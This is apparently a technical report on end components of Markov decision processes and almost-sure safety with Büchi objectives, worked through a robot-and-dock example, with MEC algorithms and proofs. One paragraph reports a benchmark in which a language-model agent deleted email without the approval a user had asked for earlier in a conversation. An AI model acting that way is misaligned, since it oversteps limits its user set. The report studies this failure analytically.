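# End components of Markov decision processes and almost-sure safety for reinforcement learning agents that must keep returning to a goal

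## What does it mean to be safe with probability one and still keep reaching a goal?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a partly random world. At each step the agent picks an action, and its current state and that action determine the probability of each possible next state. Engineers use MDPs to analyse control systems and randomized protocols. MDPs also underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error.

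Some agents have tasks that never end. A delivery robot, for example, has to keep returning to its dock without ever entering certain states. We can use the theory of end components to determine whether an agent can do both with probability one. An end component is, roughly, a part of a Markov decision process (MDP) in which an agent can stay forever while coming back to every state of that part. When we have a correct model of the MDP, the answer is complete and quick to compute. A learning agent starts without some or all of the model, and it isn't obvious how much of the answer still applies.

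### The model, and a small robot

A finite MDP has a finite set of states and, for every state $s$, a nonempty set of available actions. Each available action $a$ has a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over next states. The support of that distribution is the set of next states with probability above zero, and the support of the MDP is the set of all transitions that can happen, without their probabilities. A run is an infinite sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ in which every transition can happen.

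A policy (called a "strategy" in many papers) is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and pure if it involves no randomness. A starting state and a policy give every finite history a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These probabilities determine the probabilities of events about infinite runs.

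The example below has six states. A robot starts in the Lobby of a building and has to keep visiting the Dock.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | enter | Corridor 0.5, Lobby 0.5 |
| Dock (goal) | go | Corridor 1 |
| Corridor | slow | Dock 0.5, Corridor 0.5 |
| Corridor | fast | Dock 0.9, Ramp 0.1 |
| Corridor | shortcut | Dock 0.95, Storeroom 0.05 |
| Corridor | wait | Corridor 1 |
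| Ramp | back | Corridor 0.8, Ramp 0.2 |
| Ramp | jump | Dock 0.99, Pit 0.01 |
| Storeroom | none that leads out | Storeroom 1 |
| Pit (unsafe) | none that leads out | Pit 1 |

The Storeroom is safe, but the robot can never leave it. The Pit is the only unsafe state, and the robot can't leave it either.

### Two demands in one objective

The safety condition is that the run never enters an unsafe state. The Büchi objective, named after the logician Richard Büchi, is that the run visits some goal state infinitely often. Safety alone is easy to achieve. A robot that reaches the Corridor and then waits there forever is safe, but it does not meet the Büchi objective.

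A single parity objective can conveniently express both demands. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a run wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) uses this convention, under which a Büchi objective needs only priorities 1 and 2, with 2 on the goal states.

We add safety by making every unsafe state absorbing, so that a run that enters one stays there forever. Safe goal states get priority 2 and all other states get priority 1. A run wins if and only if it visits priority 2 states infinitely often. A run that enters an unsafe state visits only priority 1 states from then on, so it loses. The winning runs are therefore exactly the ones that stay safe and keep reaching the goal.

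Unsafe states have to be made absorbing because a parity objective ignores any finite beginning of a run. Otherwise an agent could cross an unsafe state once, keep visiting its goal, and still satisfy the objective. Making these states absorbing excludes no acceptable run, since a run that has been unsafe once has already failed. In the robot example, the Pit is already absorbing, the Dock gets priority 2, and every other state gets priority 1. The Storeroom and the Pit then count as the same kind of failure, although the robot's owner would surely prefer the Storeroom.

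Papers differ on whether the largest or the smallest priority decides. In *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, Raskin and Sankur (2018) let the smallest decide. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as the largest priority converts one convention to the other. Here, subtracting from 2 gives the Dock priority 0 and every other state priority 1.

### Four strengths of guarantee

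*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998) sorted the winning states of two-player games by degree of certainty, and de Alfaro and Henzinger (2000) listed sure, almost-sure and limit winning as modes one can study without numerical probabilities. Learning from data adds a fourth degree of certainty, which is easy to confuse with the other three.

A policy meets an objective surely if every possible run under that policy meets it. It meets the objective almost surely if the runs that meet it have total probability one. Doyen and Guha give the example of a network that loses each message with a fixed probability $p$. A sender who keeps resending fails $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows, so delivery is almost sure. It isn't sure, because the network could still lose every copy.

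The robot's situation is the same if it always drives slowly. Each attempt reaches the Dock with probability 0.5, so twenty failures in a row have a probability below one in a million, and failing forever has probability zero. After each visit, the robot again returns with probability one. Countably many events of probability one also occur together with probability one, so the robot visits the Dock infinitely often almost surely (in the long run, once every three steps on average). No policy achieves this surely, because if every action always has its unlucky result, slow driving leaves the robot in the Corridor, fast driving puts it on the Ramp, backing up leaves it there, and jumping or taking the shortcut ends in a state with no exit.

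Raskin and Sankur note that almost-sure safety is the same as sure safety. A run that enters the Pit does so after finitely many steps, and every finite history that can happen has positive probability, so a single possible unsafe run makes the probability of an accident positive. An agent that is safe with probability one is therefore safe on every run, and any exceptional runs fail only the goal.

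The next strength down is winning with probability arbitrarily close to one, or limit-surely. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a policy that succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, but it may be a different policy for each $\varepsilon$, and none of them has to reach one. For a parity objective in a single known MDP this is no weaker than almost-sure winning, because some pure memoryless policy always attains the best possible probability. The robot has only eight such policies, four choices in the Corridor times two on the Ramp. If probabilities arbitrarily close to one are within reach, one of the eight reaches one exactly. (The equivalence is a little fragile even for known models. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) contains an MDP where it fails once a second parity condition has to hold surely.)

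An agent that does not know which of several MDPs it is in may be able to win with probability arbitrarily close to one (limit-surely) but not with probability one (almost surely). Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) explain this with two card games in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. In the first, one card is missing from a standard deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and must eventually name the missing card. The player can wait until 51 different cards have turned up, which happens with probability one, and then answer with no risk of error, so the game is almost-surely winnable. In the second, the deck contains a duplicate of one card, which the player must name. The best plan is to sample for a long time and name the card that came up most often. More sampling makes a mistake less likely but never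 impossible, so the player wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

The two games rely on different kinds of evidence, and much of what a learner can and cannot guarantee depends on this difference. Seeing the seven of hearts once proves that it is not missing, just as observing a transition once proves that it can happen. A duplicate card can be detected only from how often cards appear, and those frequencies can be misleading for any finite length of time.

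The fourth strength is confidence $1-\delta$. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the usual definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm returns a policy whose chance of success is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) separates confidence in the result from the probability of staying safe. For systems with known dynamics and random disturbances of unknown distribution, its procedure certifies a region of starting states from a finite sample of disturbances. With confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, a system that starts in a certified region stays safe for all future time with probability at least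 $1-\epsilon$.

So $\epsilon$ is a risk in the run, while $\delta$ is a risk in the data that would remain even if $\epsilon$ were zero. If the sample is unlucky, nothing is guaranteed. A robot that has wrongly concluded that jumping is harmless may be certain to end up in the Pit.

### A small risk, taken forever

Suppose the robot always drives fast, and jumps whenever it lands on the Ramp. Each jump ends in the Pit with probability 0.01, so the robot survives 100 jumps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, and 500 jumps with probability below 0.01. Until it falls into the Pit, it keeps returning to the Ramp, on average once in ten drives, so the number of jumps has no limit. Since $0.99^n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, the robot ends in the Pit almost surely.

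Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a general form of this. If every opportunity carries a risk of at least $\epsilon$, whatever has happened before, then the probability of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. The opportunities need not be independent. Even if the risks shrink, a violation is still almost sure as long as their lower bounds sum to infinity.

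If the risks shrink fast enough, ruin is no longer certain. A robot that jumps with probability $2^{-k}$ at its $k$-th decision on the Ramp, and backs up otherwise, has a total risk of at most $0.01 \times (\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 0.01$, so it stays out of the Pit forever with probability at least 0.99. This is much better than endless jumping, but it is still not safe with probability one, because any positive chance of even a single jump leaves a positive chance of landing in the Pit.

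Shen and colleagues apply their result to AI agents built on language models. In their benchmark, a user states a rule, such as asking for approval before any deletion of email, and resumes the task much later without repeating it. Each test pairs such a run with one in which the user states the rule afresh. In 11.5% of all pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the fresh rule but broke the rule when it appeared only in the earlier conversation. The theorem requires a positive lower bound on the risk at every opportunity, which this average over test cases doesn't establish. The conclusion that disaster is almost sure is therefore conditional on such a bound for these agents, whereas it is unconditional for the jumping robot.

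Most work on safe reinforcement learning aims at a different kind of promise. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the commonest constraint is a limit on expected cumulative cost, while constraints that must hold at every step are the strictest. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is explicit that its limit applies to an average over runs, and that its "probability at least $1-2\delta$" refers to the randomness of learning. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who deployed their policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, also allow constraints of another form: the agent must stay in a safe set over a fixed number of steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The letter $\delta$ now stands for a risk in the run, so it pays to ask what any quoted percentage is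 a percentage of.)

A constraint of that form may suit a task that ends, but it can completely hide the danger in a task that doesn't. An episode with five jumps is safe with probability $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ and so meets a 95% requirement, yet a robot that repeats such episodes forever ends in the Pit almost surely. Shields are filters that block or replace an agent's actions according to a model of the environment. Classical shields rule out bad states entirely, while probabilistic shields accept some risk, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains.

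### What the promise rests on

Van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs*, use a test that contains no probabilities. A memoryless policy almost surely visits the goal infinitely often if it can still reach a goal state from every state it can reach. If unsafe states are made absorbing, the same test also covers safety.

Always driving slowly passes, since the robot can reach the Dock from everywhere it might be. Driving fast and jumping fails, since the robot might end up in the Pit and can't reach the Dock from there. Slow driving would still pass if it succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, though the robot would take longer. Jumping would still fail if the robot fell only once in a billion attempts, but it would pass if the probability of a fall were exactly zero.

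Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues (2011), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives*, count it as a strength of probability-one analysis that errors in the estimated probabilities do no harm. This is true only if the errors never turn a zero probability into a positive one or the reverse, a condition that matters a great deal for learning. Similarly, in the continuous systems of Wu and colleagues, staying safe forever with positive probability is possible from some state only if the safe set contains a region that no disturbance can push the system out of. One can compute such a region from the dynamics and the set of possible disturbances, without knowing how likely each disturbance is.

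A learner typically has samples, which are poor evidence for telling a small probability from zero. Someone who watches 100 jumps has a 37% chance of seeing no fall, in which case nothing they saw distinguishes this Ramp from a harmless one. Seeing at least one fall with probability 95% takes 299 jumps, or about three million if a jump fails once in a million attempts. Perez and colleagues give a two-action example in which the number of samples needed to learn how to stay put forever grows as the probability of slipping away shrinks. A learner with no prior information about the transitions therefore cannot know when it has sampled enough, and if the learner is the robot itself, it has to fall into the Pit to discover the danger.

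The rest of this report covers what knowledge of the model a probability-one guarantee requires and whether a learner has it. A learner may know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, it may be unsure whether some transitions exist, or it may have to discover the structure by sampling or acting.

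## What is an end component, and how are the largest ones found?

The robot could keep up several routines forever. It can wait in the Corridor, shuttle between the Corridor and the Dock by driving slowly, or drive fast as long as it always backs off the Ramp. No random outcome within such a routine takes the robot out of it. End components generalize this idea.

Formally, an end component consists of a nonempty set $T$ of states and, for every state $s$ in $T$, a nonempty set $A(s)$ of actions available in $s$. It has to satisfy two conditions, which Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, state in much the same way:

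- It is closed: if $s \in T$, $a \in A(s)$ and $P(s' \mid s,a) > 0$, then $s' \in T$.
- It is strongly connected: for any two states $s$ and $t$ in $T$, a path of possible transitions leads from $s$ to $t$ using only the chosen actions.

Luca de Alfaro introduced end components in his 1997 Stanford thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis had earlier used closely related sets of states in their algorithms for checking MDPs against a specification.

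By this definition the robot has nine end components. The Corridor with "wait" is one. The Dock and the Corridor with "go" and "slow" make another, and adding "wait" gives a third. The Dock, the Corridor and the Ramp with "go", "fast" and "back" make four more, since "slow" and "wait" are both optional there. The last two are the Storeroom and the Pit, each alone with its endless loop. An end component can be undesirable, as the Pit is, because the robot can stay there forever. The Lobby belongs to no end component, because its only action may lead to the Corridor and no action leads back.

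### Every run settles in an end component

End components matter because of a theorem with two halves. One half is that, under any policy, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often almost surely form an end component. This holds even if the policy is random, depends on the whole history or never settles into a pattern.

There are finitely many pairs of a state and an action, so every run uses some of them infinitely often. Suppose a run uses action $a$ in state $s$ infinitely often, and each use leads to $s'$ with probability $p > 0$, whatever happened before. The probability of missing $s'$ in the next $N$ uses is $(1-p)^N$ or less, which goes to zero as $N$ grows, so almost surely the run visits $s'$ infinitely often too. Because there are finitely many combinations of $s$, $a$ and $s'$, this almost surely holds for all of them at once, so the set of pairs that the run uses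 infinitely often is closed.

The proof that the set is strongly connected does not use probability. Every pair outside the set occurs only finitely often, so from some moment on the run uses only pairs in the set. For any two states $s$ and $t$ in the set, the run visits $s$ after that moment and later visits $t$. The part of the run between these visits is a path from $s$ to $t$ that stays in the set.

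The words "almost surely" are needed because slow driving could fail forever, though the probability of this is zero. Such a run uses only "slow" in the Corridor, and the Corridor with only that action is not an end component because "slow" may lead to the Dock.

The theorem also shows, without any arithmetic, what happens to the jumping robot. The action "jump" may lead to the Pit, and nothing leads out of the Pit, so "jump" belongs to no end component. Under any policy, the robot therefore almost surely jumps only finitely many times. If it never chooses to stop jumping, it almost surely falls eventually. The same reasoning applies to "shortcut" and the Storeroom.

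### Any end component can host a run forever

The other half of the theorem is that every end component has a policy that, from any starting state in the component, never leaves it and almost surely uses all its states and actions infinitely often. One such policy chooses uniformly at random among the actions in $A(s)$ at every visit to $s$.

The agent never leaves because the end component is closed. It also keeps visiting every state $t$ in $T$. Let $n$ be the number of states in $T$. From any state in $T$, some path of at most $n$ steps leads to $t$, and the random policy follows it with positive probability because every action and transition on the path has positive probability. Let $q$ be the smallest of these probabilities over all starting states. Each block of $n$ steps then contains a visit to $t$ with probability at least $q$, so the probability that $k$ blocks in a row contain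 none is at most $(1-q)^k$. This goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the agent almost surely reaches $t$, and by the same argument it returns after every visit. On each visit, the policy gives every action in $A(t)$ the same positive probability, so the agent also uses each of these actions infinitely often.

The Dock, the Corridor and the Ramp form an end component with five actions. In the Corridor the robot picks "slow", "fast" or "wait", each with probability one third, and in the other two states it has only one choice. In the long run it visits the Dock about once every 3.2 steps and the Ramp about once every 36.

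Any fixed positive probabilities would work, not only equal ones. An agent with memory doesn't need randomness either, because it can cycle through the actions of each state in a fixed order. A policy with neither randomness nor memory doesn't work here, since it would only ever use one of the three actions in the Corridor.

### Why there is a unique set of largest ones

A Markov decision process can have very many end components. A single state with twenty actions that all lead back to it has more than a million, one for every nonempty set of these actions. Listing them all is infeasible for most models, but it is also unnecessary.

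If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2011, *An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*). The union is closed because both parts are, and any state in one part can reach any state in the other through the shared state. A maximal end component (MEC) is one that no larger end component contains. Two different MECs can't overlap, because their union would be an end component larger than at least one of them. So every state lies in at most one MEC, there are never more MECs than states, and each MDP has exactly one MEC decomposition. Seven of the robot's nine end components merge into one in this way, which leaves three MECs.

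MECs generalize two older notions. They are the strongly connected components of a graph when the model has no chance, and the closed recurrent sets of a Markov chain when it has no choices. A closed recurrent set is a set of states that the chain, once inside, never leaves and keeps revisiting. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2019) give both comparisons in *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs*.

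### Finding them by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with the whole MDP and deletes states and actions that cannot belong to any end component. It treats the model as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another whenever some remaining action may lead there.

1. Divide the states into strongly connected components, the largest groups in which every state can reach every other.
2. Delete every action that may lead out of its group.
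3. Delete every state that has no action left, then every action that may lead to a deleted state, and so on until this stops.
4. Repeat from step 1 with what remains, until a pass deletes nothing.

In the robot example, the algorithm's first pass groups the Dock, Corridor and Ramp together and puts the Lobby, Storeroom and Pit each in a group of its own. Three actions can lead out of their group: "enter" to the Corridor, "shortcut" to the Storeroom and "jump" to the Pit. The algorithm deletes them, which leaves the Lobby without an action, so it removes the Lobby too. The next pass finds nothing to delete. The three MECs are the Dock, Corridor and Ramp with the actions "go", "slow", "fast", "wait" and "back"; the Storeroom alone; and the Pit alone.

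Now suppose the Ramp is icy, so that "back" always leaves the robot on the Ramp. The Ramp still starts in the same group as the Dock and the Corridor, because a successful jump leads to the Dock. The first pass deletes "jump" as before, but "jump" was the only way off the Ramp. The second pass therefore puts the Ramp in its own group and deletes "fast", which can now lead out of the group containing the Corridor. This leaves the Dock and the Corridor with "go", "slow" and "wait", the icy Ramp with "back", and the same two single states as before. A program that stopped after one pass would wrongly keep "fast", which can leave the robot stuck on the Ramp.

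The algorithm never deletes a state or action that belongs to an end component. An end component is strongly connected, so it lies within one group, and it is closed, so it contains no action that may lead out of that group. It also can't contain a state with no usable action, or an action that may lead to such a state. When the algorithm stops, every remaining group is closed and strongly connected, so it is an end component.

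### How long it takes

Papers on running time usually represent each action of each state as a separate vertex, giving a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges. Each pass finds the strongly connected components in time proportional to the size of the graph. Every pass except the last deletes at least one vertex, so the whole procedure takes $O(n \cdot m)$ time.

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2011), in *Faster and dynamic algorithms for maximal end-component decomposition and related graph problems*, improved this long-standing bound to $O(m \cdot \min(\sqrt m, n^{2/3}))$, partly by running several searches in lockstep. Their $O(n^2)$ algorithm, from the paper on Büchi games, is better for dense graphs. It uses the fact that a strongly connected component with no exit is always a MEC. The algorithm first looks for such components among vertices with few outgoing edges, and doubles the limit on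 outgoing edges only when it finds none. A component found only at a high limit contains a vertex with many outgoing edges, all of which stay inside the component, so the component must be large. The slower searches therefore remove many vertices at once, and the total time comes to $O(n)$ per removed vertex.

The 2019 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues uses a data structure to keep track of the components as edges are deleted, instead of recomputing them after each deletion. This reduces the expected total running time to $O(m \log^4 n)$. They also show how to maintain the MECs themselves, in near-linear total time, as a designer removes actions from the model one by one.

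The table compares the bounds for a graph with a million vertices and ten million edges, ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2.

| Method | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | $O(n \cdot m)$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Lockstep searches | $O(m \cdot \min(\sqrt m, n^{2/3}))$ | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Search by number of outgoing edges | $O(n^2)$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Components maintained under deletion | $O(m \log^4 n)$, expected | $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ |

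At this size the near-linear method doesn't have the smallest bound, because the fourth power of the logarithm is about 160,000. These bounds are all for the worst case. On the robot, the simple method needs one pass plus a check, and it has also remained popular in practice. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich (2024), in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs*, report that no probabilistic model checker (a program that checks probabilistic models against specifications) had adopted the lockstep algorithm, probably because it is complicated to implement.

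### Models too large to list

A polynomial bound in the number of states is less useful when a model has more states than a computer can list. A system of ten parts with ten settings each has ten billion combinations of settings. Symbolic algorithms therefore work on whole sets of states, which they store in compressed form as binary decision diagrams. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2021) explain in *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* that such an algorithm can access the model only through symbolic operations, such as taking the union of two sets. Its running time is usually measured by the number of these operations.

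Chatterjee's group gave a symbolic MEC algorithm with a better bound than earlier ones, but algorithms with better bounds have not reliably run faster. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, cite an evaluation in which BASIC, the plain symbolic version of repeated passes, outperformed newer algorithms with better bounds. Their algorithm, INTERLEAVE, has the same worst-case bound as BASIC, $O(n^2)$ symbolic operations, where $n$ is the number of states times the number of actions, but it saves time by deleting actions earlier.

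INTERLEAVE picks a state and computes the set $F$ of all states reachable from it. The agent can't leave $F$ once it enters, so an action outside $F$ that may lead into $F$ can't belong to any end component. INTERLEAVE deletes such actions immediately, whereas BASIC keeps them until it has found all the strongly connected components.

The icy Ramp shows how INTERLEAVE differs from BASIC. Suppose INTERLEAVE starts in the Lobby. Every other state is reachable from there but none leads back, so the algorithm deletes "enter" and the Lobby with it. Its rule for choosing the next starting point selects the state farthest from the Lobby, which is the Pit. The Pit has no exit and is a MEC. The action "jump" may lead into it from outside, so INTERLEAVE deletes "jump" immediately. This cuts the Ramp off from the Dock, so INTERLEAVE never puts the two in one group, whereas BASIC first builds that group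 and then has to break it up.

Bansal and Singh compared three algorithms on 368 models from a standard collection, the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, with a limit of four minutes per model. INTERLEAVE solved 168 models and BASIC solved 149. LOCKSTEP, a symbolic algorithm related to the lockstep method, solved only 128, although it has the best worst-case bound of the three. On the models that both algorithms in each comparison solved, INTERLEAVE was on average 3.81 times as fast as BASIC and 6.41 times as fast as LOCKSTEP. These are averages of ratios, so a few very large ratios can raise them, and INTERLEAVE was slower than BASIC on 24 models.

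None of the three finished the other 200 models in time. The collection may also bias the results for or against an algorithm in ways that are hard to predict, since its models rarely contain nontrivial MECs, according to Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich. Much of the computation in this comparison probably went into confirming that the models had few nontrivial MECs.

### A machine-checked program

An error in a MEC program could lead a designer to let an agent use an action that the algorithm should have deleted. To guard against this, Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich wrote the first computer-checked correctness proof of a MEC algorithm, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They verified a version of the repeated-pass method that sets aside finished MECs as it goes and leaves out the chain of deletions in step 3. Leaving out those deletions adds passes but doesn't change the MECs found.

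The proof connects the mathematical definition of a MEC, through the algorithm and its data structures, to low-level code in LLVM, a language that compilers translate into machine instructions. It shows that for any well-formed input with fewer than $2^{62}$ states, the program terminates and returns the input's MECs. The team built the program into mcsta, an existing model checker in the Modest Toolset software package. On 61 test models, mostly chosen to have between 500,000 and 100 million states, the verified program was about as fast as mcsta's previous code, and it finished one model on which the previous code ran out of memory.

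The proof does not cover the code that later reorders the MECs and merges certain states. It also takes the input MDP as given, so an error in how someone modelled the Ramp would go unnoticed. The verified program assigns every state to some MEC, so it would list the Lobby as a MEC with no actions. Under the definition used here, the Lobby is in no MEC, which fits the fact that the robot cannot stay there forever.

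Model checkers need MECs mainly to compute probabilities. For example, waiting in the Corridor gives the equation $x = x$ for the robot's chance of reaching some target. Any number satisfies this equation, so a method that starts with too high an estimate may never lower it. Merging each MEC into a single state removes the problem. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) went on to verify a numerical method that comes after this step.

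### Only the support matters

The definition of an end component and every step of the algorithms depend only on which probabilities are above zero. Two MDPs with the same states, actions and support therefore have the same end components. In the symbolic algorithms for Büchi objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues store only the graph and a mark that distinguishes the agent's moves from random ones. The near-linear algorithm assumes that every random choice is uniform, which does not affect the result.

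This works because the proofs use $p$ only to conclude that $(1-p)^N$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, which is true of any fixed $p$ above zero. But $p$ does have to be fixed. If "slow" succeeded with probability $2^{-k}$ on the $k$-th attempt, it would fail forever with probability about 29%, for the same reason that the jumping robot can survive if its risks shrink.

The support doesn't determine how long anything takes. Suppose there is a row of forty doors, each of which lets the agent through with probability one half and otherwise sends it back to the start. After the last door, the agent can also return to the start. The whole system is one end component, so an agent that keeps trying almost surely gets through the last door infinitely often. On average, it needs about 2.2 trillion attempts at doors to get through the last one for the first time.

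Because MECs depend only on the support, someone who knows which transitions are possible can compute the MECs before the agent takes its first step, without estimating any probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues even detect end components from simulated runs, given a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities.

A mistake about the support, however, can change the MECs. If the model left out the one-in-a-hundred chance of a fall, "jump" would appear to lead only to the Dock, and the algorithm would correctly place it in the large MEC of that incorrect model. A robot that chose at random among the actions of this MEC would almost surely land in the Pit, after about 8,200 steps on average.

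## How do end components show where the agent can stay safe and keep reaching its goal?

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can list the robot's three MECs. The designer also needs the winning region to decide whether the robot can safely start in the Lobby, which belongs to no MEC, and whether it may risk the Storeroom. The winning region is the set of all states from which some policy meets the objective almost surely.

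### Computing the winning region

For safety with a Büchi objective, the computation has four steps.

1. Delete the unsafe states. Then delete every action that may lead to a deleted state and every state that has no action left, until nothing changes.
2. Compute the MECs of what remains.
3. Keep the MECs that contain a goal state.
4. Delete every state that has no path to a kept MEC, then clean up actions and states as in step 1. Repeat until every remaining state has such a path.

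The states that remain are the winning region. In the robot example, step 1 deletes the Pit and the action "jump". The Ramp stays, because the robot can still back off it. Step 2 finds two MECs: the Dock, Corridor and Ramp together, and the Storeroom alone. Step 3 keeps only the larger one, because it contains the Dock. No path leads out of the Storeroom, so step 4 deletes it and the action "shortcut". This leaves the Lobby, Dock, Corridor and Ramp, with the actions "enter", "go", "slow", "fast", "wait" and "back".

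The Storeroom is safe but not winning, and step 1 does not remove it. A designer who stopped after step 1 would answer the safety question correctly but would still let the robot take the shortcut.

Steps 1 and 4 treat random outcomes differently. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) notes that almost-sure safety is equivalent to winning a game in which an opponent picks every random outcome. Step 1 therefore deletes an action if even one of its possible outcomes is bad. Treating the goal the same way would be far too strict, since an opponent could make slow driving fail every time. Step 4 only requires that a path to a kept MEC always stay open, because the agent will then almost surely reach one eventually.

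The unsafe states must be removed before the MECs are computed. Suppose the Pit had a ladder back to the Corridor. The Dock, Corridor, Ramp and Pit would form one large MEC that includes "jump". Someone who computed the MECs first and then discarded those containing an unsafe state would discard this one and wrongly conclude that the robot can't win.

Step 4 sometimes needs more than one pass. For example, if the Lobby door occasionally opened onto the Storeroom and the robot could also choose to stay in the Lobby, the first pass would keep the Lobby because it has a path to the Corridor. But it would delete the Storeroom and the action "enter", which could lead there. Only "stay" would be left, so the Lobby would no longer have a path to the Corridor and the second pass would delete it.

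Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the extra passes by first merging each MEC into a single state. One pass is then enough, as long as it also deletes any state outside the target that can avoid the deleted states only by looping back to itself, like the Lobby in this variant. Once the MECs are known, step 4 takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so finding the MECs dominates the total running time.

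When the Ramp is icy, "back" never gets the robot off it, so the Ramp becomes a safe MEC without a goal. Step 4 deletes it along with "fast", and the winning region shrinks to the Lobby, Dock and Corridor. A robot on the icy Ramp can't win with probability one, because it can only stay there safely forever or jump and win with probability 0.99.

A plain Büchi objective doesn't require MECs. The classical algorithm finds the same region by making unsafe states absorbing, then repeatedly deleting the states that have no path to a goal state and cleaning up as in step 1. In their 2011 paper on Büchi objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues point out that earlier algorithms of this kind do not identify any winning states until they finish. Their "win-lose" algorithm finds both winning and losing states as it runs, so it can stop early when the question is about one particular state. MECs have the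 advantage of showing where a run can settle, and they also work for objectives with more priorities.

### Why the answer is right

The proof has to show that every state the algorithm keeps is winning, and that it keeps every winning state.

No remaining action leads out of the states that the algorithm keeps, and each of these states has a path to a kept MEC. The agent can therefore always choose an action that may bring it one step closer to a kept MEC. If $n$ states remain and $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability among the remaining transitions, an agent that does this reaches a kept MEC within $n$ steps with probability at least $\alpha^n$ from any of these states. The same bound applies to every further $n$ steps until the agent gets there, so it gets there almost surely, as in the proof of the end-component theorem.

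Once the agent is inside the maximal end component (MEC), it switches to the policy that the end-component theorem provides. This policy keeps the agent in the MEC and almost surely visits every state there infinitely often, including a goal state. The agent never reaches an unsafe state, because no remaining action can lead to one.

The bound $\alpha^n$ is very crude, but the proof only requires it to be above zero. For the robot, $n=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, so the bound on the probability of reaching the good MEC within four steps is only 0.0001. The true probability from the Lobby is about 0.94.

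For the other direction, suppose some policy wins almost surely from a state $s$. It can never enter a state that step 1 deletes, because every policy has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. Its runs therefore use only states and actions that remain after step 1. By the end-component theorem, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often almost surely form an end component, and because the policy wins, this end component almost surely contains a goal state. It lies inside a MEC of the remaining model, and step 3 keeps that MEC. So the policy almost surely reaches a kept MEC from $s$. Step 4 deletes only states from which no policy can do this, so it keeps $s$.

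Chatterjee and colleagues prove both directions for every objective that depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often. Either all states of a MEC are winning or none are, because the agent can almost surely get from any of them to any other. Raskin and Sankur add that for an agent confined to one end component, the best probability of meeting a parity objective is either zero or one. A best probability strictly between zero and one, such as the 0.99 on the icy Ramp, can therefore come only from the risk of ending up in the wrong end component.

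Like the MECs, the winning region depends only on the support.

### One fixed action per state is enough

The policy in the proof changes its behaviour on reaching a MEC, and inside the MEC it may need memory or randomness. A simpler policy works for safety with a Büchi objective. In each winning state that is not a goal state, the agent always takes the same remaining action, one with a positive probability of moving it a step closer to the nearest goal state. In a goal state, it takes any remaining action. By the same argument as before, the agent almost surely reaches a goal state from any winning state, so it almost surely returns to a goal state after every visit.

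The robot can therefore enter, go, drive slowly and back off the Ramp, without remembering its history or choosing actions at random. Driving fast works equally well, since either speed may lead straight to the Dock.

Chatterjee and colleagues note that, for every parity objective, a single pure memoryless policy wins from all winning states. Chatterjee and Henzinger report in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* that winning policies need neither memory nor randomness even when an opponent controls some states, as long as the players take turns.

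### More priorities

Suppose the owner tolerates some trips over the Ramp but wants them to stop eventually. Give the Ramp priority 3, the Dock 2 and every other state 1. A run now wins if it visits the Dock infinitely often and the Ramp only finitely often. (If there were also a repair shop with priority 4, the robot could use the Ramp forever, as long as it also kept visiting the repair shop.)

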